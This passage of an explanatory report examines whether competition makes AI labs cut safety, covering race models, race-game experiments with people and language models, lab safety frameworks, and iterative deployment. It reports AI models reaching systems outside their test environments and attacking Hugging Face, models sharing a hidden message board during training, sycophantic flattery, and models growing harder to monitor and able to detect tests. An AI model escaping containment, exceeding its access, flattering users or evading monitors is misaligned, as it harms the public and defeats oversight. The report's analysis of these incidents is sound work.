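| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, labs put only 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research, which is close to a complete halt. They finish within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Much of the fall in risk also depends on waiting that long. If the rule is allowed to delay AI by at most a year, the probability of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

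Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the labs, so the 69-month figure shouldn't be read as the best speed for society. Counting the people better medicines would save during the delay would favour a shorter takeoff, while counting everyone a catastrophe would kill would favour a longer one. The comparison does show how far rivalry can push companies from the speed they would choose together, even if they cared only about their own value.

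Racing labs differ from labs under a common rule in two ways. Each racing lab ignores the losses its haste may cause its rivals, which economists call an externality. It also tries to take the prize from them, although the prize is worth the same to the industry whoever wins it. Of the 8.25 per cent threshold, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary discounting, 0.5 from the externality and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

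The contest's share in that breakdown depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes strengthen each other. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If instead each lab first took full account of the danger it created for the others, the probability would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm from its speed responds more strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize, so neither cause alone produces a race as fast as the one Gan assumes.

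The calculations also suggest that labs would offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, taking the extra power from customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, while a common rule with the same safety share would reduce it to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects September's White House accord, which covers audits and lets each company set its own speed, to lower risk without slowing the race.

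Sharing discoveries has a different effect from sharing test results. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger they all share. Gan shows that the labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, without being ordered to. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and rivals abroad could use whatever they published. The case is useful mainly as a check on the reasoning, because the race disappears when no lab can keep a lead.

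### Do more labs make the race worse?

In Gan's main calculations, each additional lab makes the others less willing to wait. The threshold for accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0 per cent with two labs to 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. A lab with more rivals can take the prize from more of them, and it counts a smaller share of the danger it creates. These calculations keep the industry's total hazard the same for any given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may put less into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises from one lab to five in every case Gan tried.

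Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

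They also identify a critical number of firms beyond which companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose the winner gains 50 if AGI is safe, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. The winner then expects 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10. But if a rival will reach AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −40. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. An executive who warns that AI could be disastrous while spending billions to build it may therefore be sincere.

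Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. They make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than that, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, and more dangerous when there are more. A restriction on computing power could therefore have opposite effects on safety in a market of two labs and a market of ten.

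Polborn, one of the three authors, had earlier found that having more than two competitors can make them less reckless. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but if any player goes past an unknown danger point, everyone suffers. A lone developer would choose a safer level than two rivals would. With more than two players, however, a slightly stronger product has less effect on who wins. The gain from loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. If the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe, two players are the worst case.

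Polborn and Gan disagree because they make different assumptions about where the danger lies. Polborn assumes that only the least restricted technology matters, so a fifth lab that behaves like the other four adds no danger. Gan treats each lab as a separate source of danger. Polborn's assumption suits a flaw common to all advanced AI, such as a shared training method that stops working above some level of capability. Gan's assumption suits accidents that can happen at each lab independently, such as losing control of a model during an internal test. Both kinds of danger are plausible, so the theory is only a weak guide to whether three labs would be safer than six. It more firmly supports the claim that two rivals will take more risk than a single developer.

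In Polborn's model, every player ends up with the same restrictions, and the player most willing to gamble on victory determines how loose those restrictions can become. The others follow even if they do not share that player's attitude, because they would lose the contest by holding back and no one would be safer. If real labs behave this way, the average lab's commitment to safety matters less than that of the most reckless serious competitor.

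Competition can also make a company wait too long. Choi and colleagues study two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately for one more period. A release shows the whole market whether the system is safe, and since the firms use similar technology, each learns about its own system from the other's. If being first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. If private tests are poor and the advantage is small, each may prefer to let the other take the risk of releasing first. As the probability that a system is unsafe rises, the usual outcome changes from releasing too early to waiting too long, and finally to neither firm releasing in the first period. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which may be reasonable for a chatbot but does not fit an open-weight model.

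### Where the numbers come from

Gan's 75 per cent and 18 months are assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its set of policy proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, offers the figures "for the sake of example" and expresses high uncertainty about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The same example supplied the three labs and a 40 per cent risk under strict regulation, which Gan used to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. The 6 per cent risk under a common rule follows from these inputs, and no one has observed any of these probabilities.

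The racing speed is also an assumption. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward early arrival to explain that choice. The 7.5 per cent sensitivity comes from that calculation and has no independent support from market data. Halving this figure lowers the research share from 50 to 8 per cent and the risk from 75 to 49 per cent, while doubling it raises them to 95 and 81 per cent.

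The labs' recent history does not show clearly how much a lab gains by being early. OpenAI lost its early lead in sales, which suggests that being early gives a lab only a brief advantage with customers. A lead in research could last much longer if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement.

Gan repeated the exercise with a 25 per cent risk at full speed instead of 75. A common rule then lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The threshold for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, or from 33 times the threshold under a common rule to about seven times. The contest now explains 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it before the externality and 20 per cent if Gan removes it after. The average is 44 per cent, which makes the externality the larger cause in this version.

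The two versions also imply very different levels of competition. In the 75 per cent case, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. In the 25 per cent case, the model's equations imply that a year's lead improves those odds by only about 12 per cent. A lab facing less danger needs less incentive to race, so the same assumed speed implies much weaker competition. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, labs would exceed the assumed speed even with no prize, simply because they are impatient and indifferent to rivals' losses. The median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.

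The length of takeoff matters too. Gan could not reproduce the assumed racing speed for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. If the strength of contest stays at its original value, labs in a 9- or 12-month takeoff put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk is slightly higher than in the main case. A common rule still produces far lower risk than racing in every version Gan tested, but the size and main cause of the difference change with the inputs.

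Some of the simplifications in Gan's model could affect its conclusions as well as its numbers. The labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't slow down after a frightening accident or speed up when a rival gets close. They also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and lose no business after a minor failure. Real labs have commercial reasons to avoid faulty products, which may make them more careful about harms that buyers notice. Those reasons do less to prevent a rare disaster that no customer has yet experienced.

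In the models, every lab also has the same beliefs about the danger. In reality, a lab's leaders may think that a catastrophe is unlikely, or that their own systems are safer than a rival's. Such leaders would see hurrying as responsible, because they think an early win for a less careful competitor is the greater danger. A shared rule would remove the commercial disadvantage of waiting, but it would not persuade them that waiting was necessary.

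## Have labs actually cut safety work because of their rivals?

The race models predict what rational competitors would do, but real people and companies may behave differently. Experimenters can record every choice in a simulated race, but the stakes are small compared with those at the labs, where outsiders rarely learn why anyone made a decision. The clearest evidence from the labs is in their promises, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both written into their safety frameworks that a rival's conduct may change what they do. There is less evidence that rivalry has reduced safety testing itself.

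### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead when the race ended won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

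Players who chose Unsafe risked losing all their earnings at the end, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

These rules give players a strong incentive to hurry. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 7 points at that maximum, and 27 when the maximum is 60 per cent. When it is 10 per cent, each can expect 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

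The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and these proved wrong. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how they played.

The researchers then looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

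The result about falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. It is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, though this is partly because Unsafe moves a player forward faster.

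Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The experiment is better evidence that people adjust their caution to what they see a competitor do. If lab executives react the same way, seeing one lab rush could lead the others to rush too.

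### How language models play the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. People had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time over the first five rounds. The figure was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

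Each model's play was also less varied than people's. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. Every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fit one of two patterns that began with both players choosing Safe.

Some of the models also responded to rivals differently from people. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do. The best predictor was the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk for two Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the prompt said the company's executive had a large appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

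Some of these choices may reflect confusion about the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven main models. The main models' results are therefore weak evidence about how a lab would behave, and a low Unsafe rate in this game does not mean a model is safe.

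### Shorter tests and missing system cards

The strongest evidence that a lab cut back its testing comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. Swan's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race* summarises what eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times. They said GPT-4 had a six-month testing period, while some of o3's testers had less than a week. One tester said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster", and called this reckless. METR had three weeks to test an earlier version of o3 and warned that more thorough work would probably reveal further abilities. OpenAI replied that the earlier version was "basically identical" to the finished one.

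This testimony comes from people close to the work, so it is better evidence than timing alone. But the tester blamed demand without naming a rival, although demand is more urgent when customers can go elsewhere. The comparison may also exaggerate the cut, because it sets the whole testing period for GPT-4 against the time some individuals had for o3.

OpenAI gave a technical reason for changing how it tested. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, the company said that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, so it wanted automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with periodic deeper studies. Automation can fit more testing into a week, but how often to release a model is still a commercial decision.

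Several labs published their safety documents late that spring, or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model "cutting edge". Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the release, and xAI had not published one for Grok 3 when Swan wrote. Only the timing connects these cases to competition. The labs may have been hurrying, or they may have given low priority to documents that no law required.

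Missing documentation also doesn't prove that a lab skipped safety tests. When DeepSeek released its open-weight model v3.2 in late 2025, the AI policy newsletter Transformer found no mention of safety testing in the system card. It could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or kept the results private. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* warned that the silence would help American companies justify cutting corners, because one more dangerous model may seem to make little difference if such models are going to exist anyway.

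### What two frameworks allow if a rival is careless

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a limited version of that reasoning. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that capability area. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

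Here the link to competition is in the policy itself, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. But the clause permits a change without requiring one, and because OpenAI must announce any change, it could not use the clause secretly without breaking its own policy. Swan writes that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, but leaves out these conditions.

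These conditions could still allow several labs to weaken their safeguards. Suppose three labs have strong, moderate and poor safeguards, and the first two adopt OpenAI's clause. Each could weaken its safeguards to just above the third lab's level if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Each reduction might look harmless by itself because the third lab's model was already available. OpenAI would make that judgement about its own product.

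Anthropic was more open about changing its policy because of competition. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of those recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

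The company explained that if one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

In the July 2026 version, Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on what its rivals are doing. They apply to models that pass its threshold for automating AI research, which the company said in November had been met.

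| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor at this level can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
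| Competitors are close and at least one cannot make a strong argument for safety | No required delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer |

The race models describe the last situation, in which Anthropic remains free to continue. OpenAI's best model is about as capable as Anthropic's, so the commitment that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead probably doesn't apply now.

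A company's own explanation is stronger evidence than timing, and Anthropic's was awkward for a lab known for its caution. But it was also convenient, because it places part of the responsibility on competitors. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promise before any rival had forced it to.

The same revision added some safety work. Anthropic must now publish regular risk reports, some of which require outside review. Its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway. Competition led Anthropic to weaken a commitment, but the change is not evidence that it dropped any particular test or safeguard.

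Labs also loosen their rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said that under the shorter interval its teams had run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones.

### Do the 2026 testing incidents show racing?

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access, according to Infosecurity Magazine. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which his office describes as one of at least 80 incidents. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety.

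No court has tested that allegation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Similar failures at several labs could mean that containing capable agents is new and difficult work in which even careful engineers make mistakes. But one would also expect such failures if all the labs were racing.

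The public record so far shows that the safeguards were inadequate, but not that competition was the reason. Evidence that managers knowingly left a weakness in place to meet a release date would point to racing. The lawsuit may reveal such evidence if it exists.

Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often revealed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. These delays are also hard to interpret, because a lab might have stayed quiet to protect its sales, or it might have needed the time to work out what had happened.

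*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A lab racing its rivals would be tempted to use that computing power for a stronger model, but the overhead doesn't show why OpenAI had not introduced the monitoring earlier.

OpenAI's response included a slowdown. In August it disclosed that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it meant to deploy. It was also holding back its largest planned frontier training run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Many research projects related to cybersecurity or its upcoming Astra model were to wait until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical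 capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

OpenAI's pause shows that it does not always put speed first, but it acted only after a highly public failure and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. It also began rewriting its framework just as a model approached the level at which the 2025 version required a halt in development. OpenAI said the changes tightened its standards. But if a lab can rewrite its own rules when they are about to apply, its promise is weaker than the original wording suggested.

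The reported disbanding of an OpenAI safety team gives even less evidence about motive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the report is right, only the timing connects the decision to competition.

### Is there a race to the top?

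Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A lab publishes a safety technique that others can adopt, or becomes known for a responsible practice that attracts talented staff. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure.

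Amodei has seen thousands of recruits, but he gives no figures, and he runs the company that the story makes look good. He also accepts that competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real", and claims that the two forces work against each other.

The spread of safety frameworks supports him. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations that had published such policies. In 2025 OpenAI noted that two of its new kinds of report paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. GovAI says these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated on testing in 2025 by examining each other's models.

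Labs may also copy each other's escape clauses. OpenAI adopted its clause about careless rivals ten months before Anthropic made its own commitments depend on competitors. Only the timing suggests imitation, and Anthropic could have reached the idea independently. But if labs publishing similar safety policies one after another is evidence of a race to the top, then their adopting similar exceptions in sequence is evidence of a race to the bottom.

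Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a lab, are a more recent test. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give them employee-level access, and Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and broad access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company cannot block their findings, although it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data.

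OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. The company chose four credible organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and none can read its internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved, and it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

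Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

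Anthropic's programme has its own weakness, because Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

Anthropic's example probably explains why Altman made his promise when he did, but it is less clear that rivalry produced the programme that followed. In between, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which calls for independent evaluation, and it presented its plan as support for that agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes the move to political pressure after the summer's incidents. Politicians and public alarm may have influenced OpenAI as much as competition for staff or customers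 did.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* also reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. The refusal may have won Anthropic some customers, but it did not stop a competitor from supplying the military.

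So far labs have copied documents and evaluation programmes more readily than commitments to wait. Writing a framework is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model, and a lab can adopt a weaker form of a practice and still get some of the credit. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals' standards when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that follows his strategy therefore has an extra reason to keep pace with the fastest competitor.

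## What is the case for rapid iteration?

Many people who build AI believe that a lab makes its models safer through iterative deployment, which means releasing them early and often, in small steps, and correcting what goes wrong. OpenAI has done more than any other lab to promote the idea. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman called it one of the company's best decisions and wrote that it had become the industry standard.

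### Why release early and often?

Ordinary use exposes faults that tests miss, partly because there is so much more of it. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a lab that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, the same fault will appear about 100 times a day.

Small steps also give people time to adapt. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with, understand and absorb each new level of capability, and that this cannot happen in a vacuum. A school that has already dealt with a mediocre essay-writing chatbot is better prepared for a good one. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* compares AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built protections such as seatbelts. The comparison also shows how slow adaptation can be. Ford began selling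 the Model T in 1908, and the United States did not require seatbelts in new cars until 1968.

Supporters of iteration also worry that a pause would make later progress more abrupt. Labs would keep adding chips while research stopped, building up unused potential that researchers call an overhang. In Gan's race model, computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that stops capability research for a year restarts with four times as much. Because research has diminishing returns, the extra chips only double the speed of progress. If the pause comes at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the model's equations imply that the takeoff lasts about 11 months once research resumes, so a year's pause postpones its end by only about five months. A rule that also stopped labs from adding chips would avoid most of this speedup.

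Early access also helps defenders. Altman wants people to use models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure as the models get better at hacking. The flaws in these systems exist whether or not a lab releases its model, and an attacker may find them with another developer's model. But a general release gives attackers the same tool on the same day as defenders. Labs avoid this by giving their strongest hacking models to vetted organisations first, so the security argument supports early access for those organisations more than rapid release to everyone.

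OpenAI traces its strategy to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The company feared that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text, so it first released only a smaller version and released the full model nine months later. Altman now calls the worry misplaced. OpenAI has described the decision as "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, but Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the gradual release was already iterative. If he is right, GPT-2 is a precedent for releasing in stages and checking between them. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have known this beforehand, so the outcome does not show that nine months of caution were a mistake.

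### What have releases revealed?

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it became hostile to some of them, and it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft admitted it had not fully foreseen that people would chat with a search engine for entertainment. On 17 February it limited each session to five questions, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. It began to relax the limit a few days later.

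OpenAI made a similar correction in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so it added one and promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch. The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

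Both companies learned something from real users that they had missed before release. But OpenAI had already tried the GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and it released the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. People often enjoy flattery, so a larger trial might have looked just as good. Giving more weight to the testers' judgement would probably have helped more.

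Sometimes a company fixes a problem only after a user has come to serious harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. That month the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and in September it introduced parental controls. More than two years earlier, long conversations had also caused problems in Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model. That failure was different, but it gave developers a reason to test long conversations thoroughly. Iteration protects later users only if the lab acts on what happened to earlier ones, who did not agree to be test subjects.

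### Errors that a lab cannot take back

Microsoft and OpenAI could correct their chatbots within days because they ran the models on their own computers. A developer cannot force a fix onto other people's copies of an open-weight or stolen model. A patch also cannot undo the release of a dangerous pathogen, or restore control over a system that is already running on other people's machines.

Releasing models in small steps is safer only if early releases give warnings that make later ones much less risky. Without such warnings, if each of 20 releases carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18 per cent. Early releases sometimes do give warnings, because a weaker model may fail in a way that causes little damage but reveals a serious weakness. However, it would be unwise to count on every danger appearing first in a mild form.

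OpenAI still believes in iterative deployment but has stopped relying on it alone. In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote that it was not the company's only safety strategy and that he expected periods in which OpenAI, other developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further. In August he still credited OpenAI's safety progress to shipping products to real users, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. But he did not expect progress to get easier as models overtook the smartest people, and he said OpenAI would have to decide when to delay development.

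By the end of November, OpenAI's position was more cautious still. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They also wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. That weakens the case for learning from release, because labs can't correct faults that nobody notices.

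These positions are compatible if they apply to different models. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argued that AI at roughly its then-current level should spread everywhere. A lab could release such models quickly and demand much stronger evidence before building or releasing anything whose mistakes might be permanent. It would then have to recognise when a model had crossed into the second category, using tests that models can increasingly detect.

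### Development and release can move at different speeds

People outside a lab learn only from the models they can use, so if a lab improves its internal models quickly but releases them slowly, the public cannot help find faults in its most capable systems. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company noticed only after the models attacked Hugging Face. ChatGPT users would not have found that fault, however many there were, because it was in the training process.

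A contributor to Observer proposed in October 2026 that labs keep developing at full speed but pass stricter tests before release, as drug companies do. The comparison works for dangers that begin at release. But OpenAI's models left the lab on their own when they reached Hugging Face's systems, which an experimental drug does not do. Delaying release would also reduce what the public can learn from ordinary use.

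Anthropic has delayed both the release of one model and the development of another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026, Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In November, the company postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to work such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Its current products stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

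A six-week delay in one training run may barely slow progress, because other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. If the company did this throughout the takeoff, the AI Futures Project's model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later.

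Time before release can still be useful. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" while it discussed GPT-5.6 with US officials in the weeks before the model's wide release, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge whether they removed serious dangers. Iterative deployment is a better argument against long release delays than against pacing development, because a lab can develop its next model more slowly while the public keeps using the current one.

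### When does delay add risk?

Whether slower development makes people safer depends on what researchers learn in the extra time. In Gan's model, the benefit of that learning has to outweigh the risk from longer exposure to existing AI systems. At the racing labs' speed, one more month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.108 through learning but raises it by 0.026 through exposure, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

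If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, training stronger models would be just as dangerous afterward, and people would have lived longer with the risks of existing models. Delay would then add risk at any pace of development, and even labs under a common rule would choose not to slow down. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

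When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, sceptics asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good objection then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not study how such behaviour arises. He compares trying to study it in those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do these things, and researchers can observe them going wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if the labs spent it on alignment.

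He proposes four uses for the time, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Labs would fix weaknesses in their monitoring, closed test environments, data management and training environments. They would also work on alignment, on methods for seeing what happens inside a model, and on better tests. The repairs are the most likely to succeed, because engineers already know a good deal about containing and monitoring software. Progress on the other three is harder to predict.

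Amodei concedes to supporters of iteration that researchers have more to study in 2026 because labs kept building stronger models, and that a permanent halt in 2023 would have left them with systems too weak to show the problem. But alignment research was not the only way to use the time. In 2023, labs could have improved their security and governments could have trained inspectors without waiting for a more dangerous model.

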